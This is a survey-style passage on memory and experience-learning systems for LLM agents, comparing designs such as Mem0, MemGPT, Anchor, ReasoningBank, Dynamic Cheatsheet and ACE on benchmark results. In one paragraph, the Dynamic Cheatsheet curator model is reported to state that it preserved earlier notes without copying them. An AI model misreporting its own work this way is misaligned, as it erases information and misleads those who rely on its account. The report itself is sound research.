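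Mem0's own tests suggest that resolving contradictions is still hard. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, the new version scored 35.7 out of 100 on this task with histories of one million tokens, its lowest score among the ten categories. With ten million tokens it scored 32.5. It did better on questions about updated knowledge, scoring 65.0 with one million tokens and 75.0 with ten million. The company published no BEAM scores for the old version, so it is unclear whether deleting entries would have worked better.

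### Letting the agent edit its own notes

Mem0 uses a separate process to write entries, but in *MemGPT* (2023) the agent writes them itself. *MemGPT* borrows an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast main memory and its large, slow disk. The "main context" is the text in the model's context window, including instructions, recent messages and notes that the model can edit. The "external context" holds everything else, including the complete conversation history. The model calls functions to search the external context, bring text into the window, or save text outside it.

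If the user moves, the agent can replace "New York" with "San Francisco" in its notes. This loses less information than a deletion in Mem0's original design, because the agent can still search the earlier messages in the external context. However, the agent has to notice that its notes need editing while it is also answering the user. Du (2026) observes in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that the quality of such a memory depends on how well the model follows instructions and how clearly the prompt explains the memory functions.

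Apart from Mem0's graph version, neither design records how entries relate to each other. *A-MEM* (2025) adds links, following the Zettelkasten method of keeping many short, cross-referenced notes. For each new memory, a language model writes a description, keywords and tags. An embedding search finds related notes, and the model decides which to link to the new one. The model can also rewrite the descriptions and tags of the older notes. A note about the move could therefore link to the one about the dentist, and the model could add that the dentist is in the user's former city. These rewrites can also spread a misunderstanding to notes that were correct.

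Reports of how well A-MEM works conflict. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, it consistently beat simpler stores with six different models. But when Chhikara and colleagues ran it on LoCoMo, it answered 48.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.0% for ordinary retrieval. They developed Mem0, a competing system, and their A-MEM run also scored below previously published results on a measure of word overlap, so their setup may have put A-MEM at a disadvantage.

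### Consolidation and forgetting

An agent can often learn more from a pattern across entries than from any single entry. Du gives the example of a user who corrects an agent's date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1. The agent could store all three corrections, or just store the conclusion that the user prefers the day before the month. Turning episodes into a general fact is called consolidation, and a program can do it between sessions, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

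Du writes that most systems need a developer's rule or a scheduled summary to trigger consolidation, and that the results are hard to check. Mem0 acknowledged a similar gap in its 2026 announcement. If a user orders pad thai every Friday for two months, a store can hold eight accurate records of the orders and still be no help in choosing a restaurant. The company said it planned to add a way to recognize such patterns later.

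Repeated consolidation can also remove important details. In another of Du's examples, a user tells an agent on the first day to "never call the production database directly". Because the instruction appears only once, it may survive the first summary but disappear by the third. If each summary kept a detail with probability 0.8, the chance of it surviving three would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Du recommends keeping the original records as well, as GrepMem does, although the agent has to suspect that something is missing before it searches them.

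Forgetting can mean deleting an entry or making it harder to retrieve. In MemoryBank, an earlier memory system for chatbots, memories fade over time, but recalling a memory strengthens it. Mem0 lowers the ranking of entries that the agent hasn't used recently, but never hides or deletes them for this reason. Both methods share the weakness of the recency score in *Generative Agents*. An outdated home address that comes up every week will stay prominent, while a rarely needed record of an allergy will fade.

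When a user wants information removed, the system has to delete the entry and anything derived from it, not just rank it lower. This is difficult once consolidation has mixed several sources into one summary.

Luo and colleagues cite studies in which agents got worse when their memory grew without limit, because errors spread through the store. It may therefore be better to keep bad entries out than to store everything and rely on good retrieval.

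### Testing a lesson before storing it

A fact about a user is either true or false, but a lesson such as "check the cupboards before the fridge" is harder to judge because it can sound sensible and still be useless or harmful. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Anchor, which tests each lesson on the decision it came from.

1. The agent finishes a task. It then reviews the trajectory and the outcome, and picks up to five steps that mattered.
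2. It gives each step a credit between −1 and 1. Positive credit means that the action was good and the agent should repeat it. Negative credit means that it was a mistake.
3. It writes a short lesson for each step.
4. The program restores the exact prompt that the model saw at that step and runs the model twice, once with the lesson added and once without. It records how probable each available action is, but doesn't carry any of them out.
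5. The program stores the lesson only if the probabilities moved far enough and in the right direction.

To measure how far they moved, let *P*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* without the lesson, *P′*(*a*) the probability with it, and *m*(*a*) the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

*S* = ½ Σ *P*(*a*) log₂(*P*(*a*)/*m*(*a*)) + ½ Σ *P′*(*a*) log₂(*P′*(*a*)/*m*(*a*))

where both sums run over the available actions. *S* is 0 if the lesson changes nothing and 1 bit if the two distributions have no action in common. For example, suppose there are two actions and the lesson changes their probabilities from 50% each to 75% and 25%. The averages are 62.5% and 37.5%, and *S* is 0.049 bits. Anchor requires at least 0.05 bits for a lesson from a good action and 0.12 bits for a lesson from a mistake.

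*S* measures the size of a change but not whether it is an improvement. If the first action always succeeds and the second always fails, the lesson above raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%. A lesson that changed the probabilities of the two actions to 25% and 75% would have the same *S* but lower the chance of success from 50% to 25%. The larger the shift, the more harm a lesson can do if it favors the wrong action.

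Anchor therefore applies a second test with the lesson in the prompt. A good action must be the model's top choice, and its probability must have risen by at least 0.04. For a mistake, either its probability must have fallen by at least 0.10, or the model must now prefer another action.

Lessons from ALFWorld, the household simulation also used to evaluate MemRL, illustrate both tests. In one task, the agent had to look at an alarm clock under a desk lamp, and it correctly went to desk 1 first. In another, it had to heat an apple, but it opened the microwave instead of using the available "heat" command and eventually ran out of steps.

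| Lesson | Original action | Probability before and after | *S* (bits) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to desk 1 leads to the target objects | Go to (good) | 0.835 → 0.995 | 0.074 | Stored |
| You have reached desk 1; check for the clock | Go to (good) | 0.835 → 0.148 | 0.375 | Rejected |
| Heat the apple directly; don't open the microwave | Open (mistake) | 0.935 → 0.005 | 0.806 | Stored |

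The rejected lesson had five times the effect of the first. It described the walk to the desk as already complete, so the model tended to look around from the middle of the room. A person reading the two lessons could easily miss the difference.

The thresholds can also exclude useful lessons. Yin and colleagues prove that a lesson can change the expected result of a decision by at most *B* · √(2 ln 2 · *S*), where *B* is the gap between the best and worst actions. At 0.05 bits, this limit is 26% of the gap. Anchor would reject the lesson that raised the chance of success from 50% to 75%, because its *S* is just below the threshold.

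The test for mistakes is also loose. It checks that the model has moved away from the wrong action without checking that the new action is right. In ALFWorld, the program compares only the first token of each action, which is usually the verb. "Take apple 1" and "take mug 2" therefore count as the same action, and a lesson that sends the agent to the wrong object can appear to have no effect.

### How much the filter helped

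Yin and colleagues applied the test to 2,785 candidate lessons from ALFWorld, and most barely changed the probabilities. These lessons may have been redundant, or the model may not have used them. Some of the others made good actions less likely or mistakes more likely.

To see whether filtering improved later work, the researchers let the agent build its store on 200 tasks, then tested the agent on 402 new tasks without adding to the store. The results below are for Qwen3.5-27B as the backbone model.

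| Lessons stored | Success on new tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.19 |
| Every candidate | 73.38 |
| Those with a large enough shift | 74.88 |
| Those passing both tests, from good actions only | 86.82 |
| Those passing both tests, from mistakes only | 83.83 |
| All those passing both tests | 96.27 |

Filtering by size alone gained six tasks out of 402, and adding the direction test gained another 86. The full system also stored 41% fewer entries than the version that kept every candidate. All the versions with lessons used the same procedure to write them, so this comparison is the best evidence that the choice of lessons made the difference.

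Anchor's lead over other memory systems is smaller. SimpleMem, which compresses past interactions, reached a 92.54% success rate with the same model, with 15 fewer successes than Anchor. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Anchor scored 73.50 out of 100, and ReasoningBank, which writes strategies from past attempts, came second with 62.74. Replaying decisions requires extra model calls, but Anchor still used about 34% fewer tokens in total than ReasoningBank on WebShop.

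Some of the store's content came from a prompt rather than the agent's experience. The prompt for reviewing trajectories included the rule that heating tasks don't require opening the microwave. The microwave lesson in the table above repeats that rule, so it isn't evidence that the agent discovered the rule itself.

### A memory for users in a simulated kitchen

Yin and colleagues also ran Mem0 on ALFWorld, where the agent did far worse with it than with no memory. With the smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, the agent succeeded on 12.69% of the tasks using Mem0 and 46.27% without memory. With Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 11.94% and 61.19%.

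This may be partly because Mem0 was built to remember facts about people. A user's home city stays the same for years, but "the apple is on the counter" may be false in the next simulated kitchen. A household agent needs to remember procedures, such as washing the apple before putting it away. Yin and colleagues don't say which version of Mem0 they ran. If it was the original, it may also have ignored much of what the agent did, as it ignored the assistant's flight booking.

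This mismatch could explain why Mem0 didn't help, but not why it did so much harm. With Qwen2.5-14B, Mem0 succeeded on 48 of the 54 tasks that involve examining an object, which is better than the agent without memory. It succeeded on only three of the other 348 tasks, which all end with putting an object somewhere. A recurring fault at that last step, perhaps in how the researchers connected Mem0 to the simulation, could produce these results. The researchers don't offer an explanation. On WebShop, Mem0 did slightly worse than no memory with one model and somewhat better with the other.

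Like Mem0, three of the other eight memory systems that the researchers compared with Anchor scored below the agent without memory when used with Qwen2.5-14B. One was SimpleMem, which scored 32.84% with this model but came second with the larger one. A memory system that works well with one backbone model can evidently reduce performance with another.

### What the replay leaves open

Anchor tests a lesson at the one decision where it is most likely to fit. The lesson about desk 1 passes because the alarm clock was there. In another room the clock may be on a shelf, and the same advice would send the agent to the wrong place. The retrieval procedure has to keep the lesson out of the prompt in such a room, and passing the test doesn't make that easier.

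Other stored lessons are more general. One is to clean an object as soon as the agent reaches the sink if the task requires the object to be clean. The agent retrieved this lesson in two later tasks, with different apples, and cleaned the apple both times. But the replay doesn't distinguish a general lesson from one that is true of only one room.

The direction test also relies on the agent's judgement of which actions were good. If the agent blames the wrong step for a failure, Anchor will store a lesson that steers the agent away from a correct action. Yin and colleagues show that stored lessons can't lower the expected result if the changes they cause favour better actions in every situation the agent reaches. Their program can't check this condition, so the evidence that the lessons help comes from scores on new tasks.

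Those new tasks were of the same six kinds as the ones that produced the lessons, in the same simulation, so the scores are weak evidence of how an agent would do on a different kind of work. Anchor would be hard to use for coding, where an agent can write almost anything and there is no short list of actions to compare. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. Yin and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's plans or repeated answers with and without the lesson, but they haven't tested this.

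## How does stored experience improve later work?

Anchor tests each lesson on the decision it came from, but a lesson is useful only if it helps with a later task. Several research groups have measured whether lessons help later by giving an agent a series of tasks while its store grows. Their systems differ in what they store and in how they tell a success from a failure.

### The cycle

Sarukkai and Zhang, in *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents*, describe a cycle of four steps.

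1. Attempt. The agent works on a task, and the scaffold records the trajectory.
2. Judge. A verifier decides whether the attempt succeeded. It can be a test suite, the simulated environment or a language model that reads the trajectory.
3. Store. The system saves the attempt, or something shorter that it extracts from it.
4. Retrieve. When a similar task arrives, the scaffold adds the entry to the prompt.

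A retrieved entry changes the model's input but not its weights, and the output depends on both. If the prompt contains the entry "set the variable before running the tests", the model will probably set it first, instead of running the tests and having to find out why they fail. If someone deletes the entry, the agent will go back to its old behaviour.

Retrieving an entry doesn't guarantee an improvement. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods, point out that an entry may repeat what the agent already knows or recommend something it would have done anyway. An entry can also change the agent's behaviour for the worse. They define improvement as the expected difference in score between the updated agent and the old one:

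Δ*J* = E[*s*(*A′*, *q*; *B*) − *s*(*A*, *q*; *B*)]

*A* is the agent before the update and *A′* is the agent after it. *q* is a task of the kind the agent is supposed to improve at, *s* is the score, and *B* is a limit on computation that applies to both agents. Without the limit, an agent could score higher just by making more attempts.

### Four ways to store Monday's work

An agent could store what it learned from the date bug in any of these forms.

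| Form | What the store would hold | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Every search, edit and test run from Monday, in order | It is long, and the agent may copy Monday's detours |
| Lesson | "If a date is wrong by a few hours, check which time zone the helper assumes" | The agent has to work out how to apply it |
| Workflow | Reproduce the bug; find the shared helper; check its time zone; correct the caller; set the variable; run the tests | The steps may not suit a different bug |
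| Code | A script that sets the variable and runs the tests | It can break when the project changes |

If Tuesday's bug involves the same helper, the trajectory, workflow, lesson and script would all help, and the trajectory might help most because it names the exact files. If the bug is in how the program rounds prices, most of the trajectory is irrelevant, but the script still works. In a different repository, the script is probably useless, and only the lesson and parts of the workflow might still help.

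Three systems from 2023 tried some of these forms. After a failed attempt, Reflexion has the agent write down what went wrong and read the note before retrying the same task. ExpeL extracts insights from past attempts for use on other tasks. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, builds longer programs from ones it has saved. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) later added workflows extracted from trajectories. Zhou and colleagues caution that a better score on a second attempt at the same task, as in Reflexion, is not evidence that the memory would help with other tasks. Some of the gain may also come from the extra attempt.

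One advantage of storing code is that a program can often check it first. In one project that Sarukkai and Zhang describe, an agent writes operators, the basic building blocks of machine-learning software, in a specialised programming language. It compiles and tests each operator and keeps only those that work. The stored operators serve as examples for writing harder ones and form a library that people can use.

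### Reusing whole successes

*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) tests the simplest form of the cycle, in which the agent saves complete successful trajectories. The agent starts with a few human-written examples. For each task, it retrieves examples with similar goals and writes a plan. It then alternates between reasoning and acting, and at each step it retrieves the parts of past trajectories that best match its current situation. If the environment reports success, the program adds the new trajectory to the store. It discards failed trajectories because it cannot identify which steps were at fault.

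The agent used GPT-4o-mini. It built its store on training tasks and was then tested on separate tasks in ALFWorld, InterCode-SQL (writing database queries) and Wordcraft (combining elements to make new ones). The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Benchmark | Human examples only | With all its own successes | With selected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 73 | 89 | 93 |
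| InterCode-SQL | 75 | 79 | 82 |
| Wordcraft | 55 | 64 | 69 |

On ALFWorld, saving successes helped about as much as switching to the larger model GPT-4o, which reached 88% with only the human examples. Most of the gain came early, with the agent reaching 84% after 100 training tasks and 89% after 3,500. As the store grows, the agent retrieves each new example less often, so each one adds less.

The five runs also produced stores of quite different quality from the same training tasks. An early success influences how the agent solves later tasks, and so which trajectories it saves next. Sarukkai and colleagues used this variation to select better examples. They grew five stores in parallel and, each time the number of attempted tasks doubled, replaced the worst store with a copy of the best. They also gave each trajectory *τ* a value:

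*Q*(*τ*) = Σ *oᵢ* *fᵢ*(*τ*) / Σ *fᵢ*(*τ*)

Here *oᵢ* is 1 if task *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *fᵢ*(*τ*) is how often the agent retrieved the trajectory during that task. If the agent retrieved a trajectory four times in a successful task and once in a failed one, the trajectory's value is 4/5, or 0.8. For each training task, the final store keeps only the successful trajectory with the highest value. This step can remove trajectories that succeeded despite bad decisions. As in MemRL, though, a useless example can gain credit from successes it didn't cause. Selecting trajectories this way also takes about five times as many model calls during training.

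Retrieving examples produced much of the gain from training GPT-4o-mini's weights on the selected trajectories. Training gave a larger gain on ALFWorld (23 points against 20) and Wordcraft (19 against 14), but a smaller one on InterCode-SQL (4 against 7).

### One set of notes

Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a single set of notes instead of a collection of trajectories. In its basic version, the model reads the notes, answers a question, and then rewrites the notes:

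*M*ᵢ₊₁ = Cur(*M*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

*M*ᵢ is the current set of notes, *x*ᵢ the question and *y*ᵢ the model's answer. Cur, the curator, is the same model with different instructions. It must judge without an answer key whether the answer was right and worth remembering. In a second version, the system first retrieves the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them. The curator uses these to revise the notes before the model answers the new question.

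Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, tested both versions with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its prompt also contains advice on solving problems and running Python code, which could raise scores by itself, so they ran the same prompt with the notes left empty. In another control, they pasted in similar earlier questions and answers, uncurated. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column is for the second version.

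| Task | Model | Plain prompt | Empty notes | Past answers pasted in | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24 | Claude | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Completing equations | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 99.2 |
| AIME 2020–24 (competition maths) | Claude | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Claude | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
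| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 57.1 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | GPT-4o | 53.2 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 51.2 |

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination. It saved the program in its notes and reused it for the remaining puzzles. This worked even on new puzzles because the same program solves them all. Claude kept doing the arithmetic without a program, so its notes were of little use.

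GPQA questions have no common solution. With stored notes, Claude answered 17 more of the 198 questions correctly than with empty notes, while GPT-4o did not improve. The jump from 10% to 99% is therefore a poor estimate of how much such notes help when each question needs different reasoning.

Claude's AIME score rose by 34 points overall. The controls also show that 23 of those points came from the advice in the prompt, another nine from pasting in earlier answers, and less than two from curating the notes.

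Smaller models benefited less. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, GPT-4o-mini scored 16.7% with the plain prompt and 13.3% with the second version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, a difference of one question. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that smaller models find too few correct solutions to fill the notes with good advice, and also have trouble using the notes they have.

### Learning from failures too

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons from failures as well as successes. When the agent finishes a task, the backbone model reads the trajectory and labels it a success or a failure. In a second call, the model writes up to three lessons. For a success, it explains why the approach worked, and for a failure, it looks for the cause and a way to avoid it. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content, and the instructions forbid mentioning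 particular websites or queries. The program adds the lessons to the store without checking or merging them. For a new task, the program finds the most similar earlier task by embedding and puts that task's lessons in the prompt.

The main test used 684 tasks from WebArena, in which an agent operates realistic copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The agent worked through the tasks in sequence, starting with an empty store. Ouyang and colleagues compared their lessons with the complete trajectories stored by a system called Synapse and with AWM's workflows, using the same retrieval procedure for all three. The table shows success rates in per cent.

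| Backbone model | No memory | Trajectories | Workflows | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

Lessons did best with every model, but they were also the only type of memory that drew on failures. In a separate test on the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, 44.4% with workflows and 40.6% with trajectories. Lessons beat workflows by only four tasks when both came from successes. Adding failures raised the score to 49.7% with lessons but lowered it to 42.2% with workflows, presumably because a workflow taken from a failed attempt describes steps that don't work, whereas a lesson can be to avoid those steps. These results come from the paper that introduced ReasoningBank, and two later projects, ALMA and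 MemEvolve, have re-tested methods of this kind.

The model's judgments of its own attempts were often wrong. On the shopping tasks, they matched the true outcome 72.7% of the time. The researchers simulated judges of different accuracy to see how much this mattered. Success rates were similar with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and highest with the true outcomes.

Ouyang and colleagues also let the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts before writing lessons. This raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena from 48.8% to 51.8%, but required many more model calls.

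### How rewriting erases detail

Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator has to write out the complete notes at every update, including everything that should stay the same. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that instead of copying the earlier notes, the model sometimes just wrote that it had preserved them. The next call receives only that remark, so the earlier notes are lost.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind MemRL, recorded a more extreme case in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps such as email. After 60 updates the notes were 18,282 tokens long, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next update reduced them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. The researchers call this "context collapse" and attribute it to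 a model's tendency to summarise a long text when it has to rewrite it. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so one bad summary can erase notes accumulated over dozens of tasks.

The ACE system stores an agent's notes as a list of short items, called a "playbook", and never has a model rewrite the whole list. Each item has an identifier, a text, and two counters, one for how often the item helped the agent and one for how often it misled the agent.

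1. The agent attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and marks which items were useful or misleading.
2. A second call to the model, the Reflector, reads the attempt and draws lessons from it. It can revise them over several rounds.
3. A third call, the Curator, turns the lessons into a few new items.
4. An ordinary program appends the new items and updates the counters. It also uses embeddings to find and remove near-duplicates.

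After Tuesday's repair, for example, the Curator might write only "Invoice exports also use the date helper". The program would add this to the list without rewording Monday's item about the environment variable. The method also saves money because the model writes much less text. On FiNER, a task of labelling terms in financial documents, updating the notes during the test cost $2.90 with ACE and $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

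The drawback of ACE is a longer prompt. On AppWorld, the agent processed about 366,000 input tokens per task with ACE and 172,000 without it, although the provider can store repeated text and charge less for it. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that some tasks don't need a long playbook. For the Game of 24, one reusable rule may be enough.

### What ACE gained

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles. The score is the average of four completion rates, one for single tasks and one for groups of related tasks at each of two difficulty levels.

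| Method | Source of the notes or prompt | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added notes | – | 42.4 |
| GEPA, which optimises a prompt | Training tasks, with correct answers | 46.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Earlier test tasks | 51.9 |
| ACE | Earlier test tasks | 56.1 |
| ACE | Training tasks, without correct answers | 57.2 |
| ACE | Training tasks, with correct answers | 59.4 |
| ACE | Training tasks, then earlier test tasks | 59.5 |

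In the paper's main comparison, ACE scored 59.5% after building a playbook on the training tasks, 7.6 points ahead of Dynamic Cheatsheet. When ACE started without a playbook, its lead was 4.2 points. The two systems update their notes differently, but ACE also has a separate Reflector. Without the Reflector and repeated passes over the training tasks, ACE still scored 55.1%, so those two features account for about four points of its 17-point gain.

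ACE needed no correct answers on AppWorld because the agent could see whether its code ran. FiNER offers no such signal, and the model alone scored 70.7% on it. With ACE, the score rose to 76.7% when ACE received the correct answer after each test question. Without those answers, ACE's playbook lowered the model's score to 67.3%. Dynamic Cheatsheet fell to 68.3% under the same conditions, also below the model's own score.

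Zhang and colleagues tested how many bad lessons ACE could tolerate by instructing the Reflector to produce harmful ones at regular intervals while ACE learned from FiNER's training tasks. Accuracy was 78.3% normally, 76.1% with a harmful update at every fifth step, and 66.7% with one at every step. This fits ReasoningBank's result with unreliable judges. Occasional mistakes do limited damage, but the agent needs feedback that is right most of the time.

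People designed ACE's procedure, and the agent only fills in the playbook. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats that procedure as one option among many and lets an agent revise it. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many attempts.

### Fixing bugs in real repositories

Fixing the date bug is most like the work of agents that repair existing software. *SWE-Exp* (2025) describes a memory for such agents, with entries extracted from both successful and failed repairs. Some entries cover how to understand a reported issue, and others cover specific code changes. When a new issue arrives, the agent retrieves the relevant entries and adapts them.

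Zhou and colleagues' survey includes ReasoningBank, which Ouyang and colleagues tested on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. The agent inspected and edited each repository through command-line instructions, and a language model again judged its attempts.

| Backbone model | Measure | No memory | Trajectories | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Issues resolved (%) | 34.2 | 35.4 | 38.8 |
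| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average steps | 30.3 | 30.7 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Issues resolved (%) | 54.0 | 53.4 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average steps | 21.1 | 21.0 | 19.8 |

With lessons, the two models resolved 23 and 17 more issues than without memory, in slightly fewer steps. Complete trajectories made almost no difference. The totals combine issues in repositories the agent had already worked on with issues in unfamiliar ones, so a lesson about where one project keeps its tests could raise them as much as a general debugging strategy.

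CTIM-Rover, another system in the survey, added both kinds of entry, general and repository-specific, to an existing repair agent, AutoCodeRover. It did no better than AutoCodeRover alone. Its developers think irrelevant memories and examples probably distracted the model.

### Familiar tasks and new ones

Most of these experiments, including Anchor's, test the agent on new tasks of a kind it has seen before. The gains therefore apply to an agent that keeps doing similar work, and many people would use one this way.

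On the 29 WebArena tasks that require using several websites together, an agent with ReasoningBank completed only one more task than an agent with no memory when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash (four instead of three), two more with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ouyang and colleagues present these gains as evidence that ReasoningBank's lessons transfer.

Mind2Web, another web benchmark, has more tasks of this sort. Its three test sets contain new tasks, new websites and new domains, such as a different type of business. The table shows the percentage of individual steps the agent got right.

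| Test set | Flash, no memory | Flash, lessons | Pro, no memory | Pro, lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 40.3 | 44.9 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| New websites | 31.7 | 33.9 | 34.8 | 36.9 |
| New domains | 31.9 | 36.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |

The lessons helped in new domains at least as much as elsewhere. But "new" may mean that the domains were absent from the benchmark's training data, not from the agent's store. If the store starts empty and grows during the test, as in the general description of the method, the agent may already have lessons from the same website by its hundredth task in a new domain. The improvement in single steps also rarely led to a finished task. Of the 912 tasks in new domains, the share completed without a mistake rose from 1.0% to 1.6% with Flash and from 1.4% to 1.7% with Pro.

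## How much does memory help, and is a longer context better?

The WebArena and SWE-Bench experiments tested whether stored experience improves an agent's later work. Memory software companies usually advertise scores from a different kind of test, in which a system answers questions about old conversations. A system can often pass such a test by rereading the whole conversation, and a high score doesn't show that an agent gets better at its job.

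### Questions about old conversations

Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on LoCoMo, a benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana et al., 2024). It contains ten conversations, each between two fictional people. A conversation has as many as 32 sessions and averages about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens. Developers normally use 1,540 of the benchmark's questions about these conversations. *AMA* (2026), which proposes a memory run by several agents, reports that 841 of these need a single fact, 282 need several, 321 are about time and 96 also need general knowledge.

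One question is what kind of painting Caroline shared with Melanie on October 13, 2023, and the answer in the key is an abstract painting with blue streaks. A language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, compares each answer with the key and marks it correct or wrong. *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) reprints the judge's instructions, which are to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the key. The highest score found is 94.7%, which the memory company Zep claims for its own product in *Agent memory built for production*.

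*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. Each question has its own chat history, with the relevant sessions hidden among unrelated ones. Each history is about 115,000 tokens long in the smaller version and 1.5 million in the larger one. For example, a user says she goes to yoga twice a week, then in a later session says three times. The correct answer to how often she goes is three times. Other questions are about dates, require combining several sessions, or have no answer in the history, in which case the system should say so. GPT-4o grades the answers, and its grades agreed with those of human experts more than 97% of the time. The highest score found is 94.4%, which Mem0 reported for its own system.

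### Recalling a mistake and avoiding it

An assistant can recall a fact when asked for it and still fail to use it. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) adds questions that test this. *We audited LoCoMo*, by penfieldlabs, gives an example in which a user says she has adopted a rescue dog and later asks what pet food to buy, without mentioning the dog. As the conversations grew longer, models still recalled simple facts well, but their performance on questions like the one about pet food fell sharply.

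A coding agent can fail in the same way. If the developer asks about a fix that failed on Monday, the agent may find the record and describe the fix correctly. But on Tuesday it may try the same fix again, because the new bug report doesn't mention Monday's attempt and the agent never searches for it.

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent improves as it works. It turns ten existing datasets into sequences of tasks. After each task, the agent learns whether it succeeded and updates its memory. The paper distinguishes recall, such as remembering the solutions of 2*x*² + 3*x* − 1 = 0, from improvement, such as remembering that the quadratic formula solves equations of that kind. It scores questions by the share answered correctly, and longer tasks by the share completed and a measure of partial progress.

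The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed in four simulated environments, including ALFWorld.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27 | 24 |
| ReAct, which reasons between actions | 32 | 57 |
| Mem0 | 31 | 50 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 30 | 49 |
| ExpRAG | 46 | 63 |
| ReMem | 50 | 78 |

Neither Mem0 nor Agent Workflow Memory beat ReAct, which stores no lessons. Other hand-made designs have also failed to beat an agent without memory. ExpRAG only retrieves records of similar past tasks, while ReMem also lets the agent pause during a task to reorganise its memory and remove unhelpful entries. Wei and colleagues developed both ExpRAG and ReMem, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

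Accurate records of failures can also hurt performance. When the store included failed attempts as well as successes, ExpRAG's success rate on ALFWorld with Gemini fell from 59% to 25%. ReMem's fell only from 66% to 57%, perhaps because it could remove bad entries. With Claude, ExpRAG didn't get worse on ALFWorld, but its success rate fell from 46% to 27% on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments.

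ReMem helped most when the tasks were similar. On the question sets, which vary more, it raised the average score from 59% to 65% with Gemini and from 54% to 58% with Claude. Mem0 lists a newer benchmark, Microsoft's STATE-Bench, that also scores agents on tasks.

### Reading the whole history

If the history fits in the context window, the simplest form of memory is to paste it all in. This worked poorly in 2024. GPT-4o correctly answered 87.0% of LongMemEval's questions when Wu and colleagues gave it only the relevant sessions, but 60.6% when they gave it the complete 115,000-token history.

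Newer models do better. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) gave GPT-5-mini either the full history or the entries Mem0 retrieved from it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Average history (tokens) | Mem0 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 15,966 | 57.7 | 92.9 |
| PersonaMem v2 | 22,997 | 62.5 | 69.8 |
| LongMemEval | 101,601 | 49.0 | 82.4 |

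On LongMemEval, Mem0 supplied only about 1,000 tokens per question, and it failed to store some details. For example, it recorded that a user liked art-themed day trips but not the dates of her museum visits, so the model couldn't work out how many days had passed between them. It also kept "yoga twice a week" after the user had said it was three times a week. The gap was smallest on PersonaMem v2, which asks about stable preferences and habits.

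The set-up probably put Mem0 at a disadvantage, because a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the memory entries and GPT-5-mini saw only 20 of them per question. A full history also helps only if the model can use it. With the full history, the open model GPT-OSS-120B answered 48.2% of LongMemEval's questions correctly, about the same as GPT-5-mini with Mem0.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit didn't measure response time. In Chhikara and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 was six points less accurate than reading the full conversation, but it cut the 95th-percentile response time by 91%.

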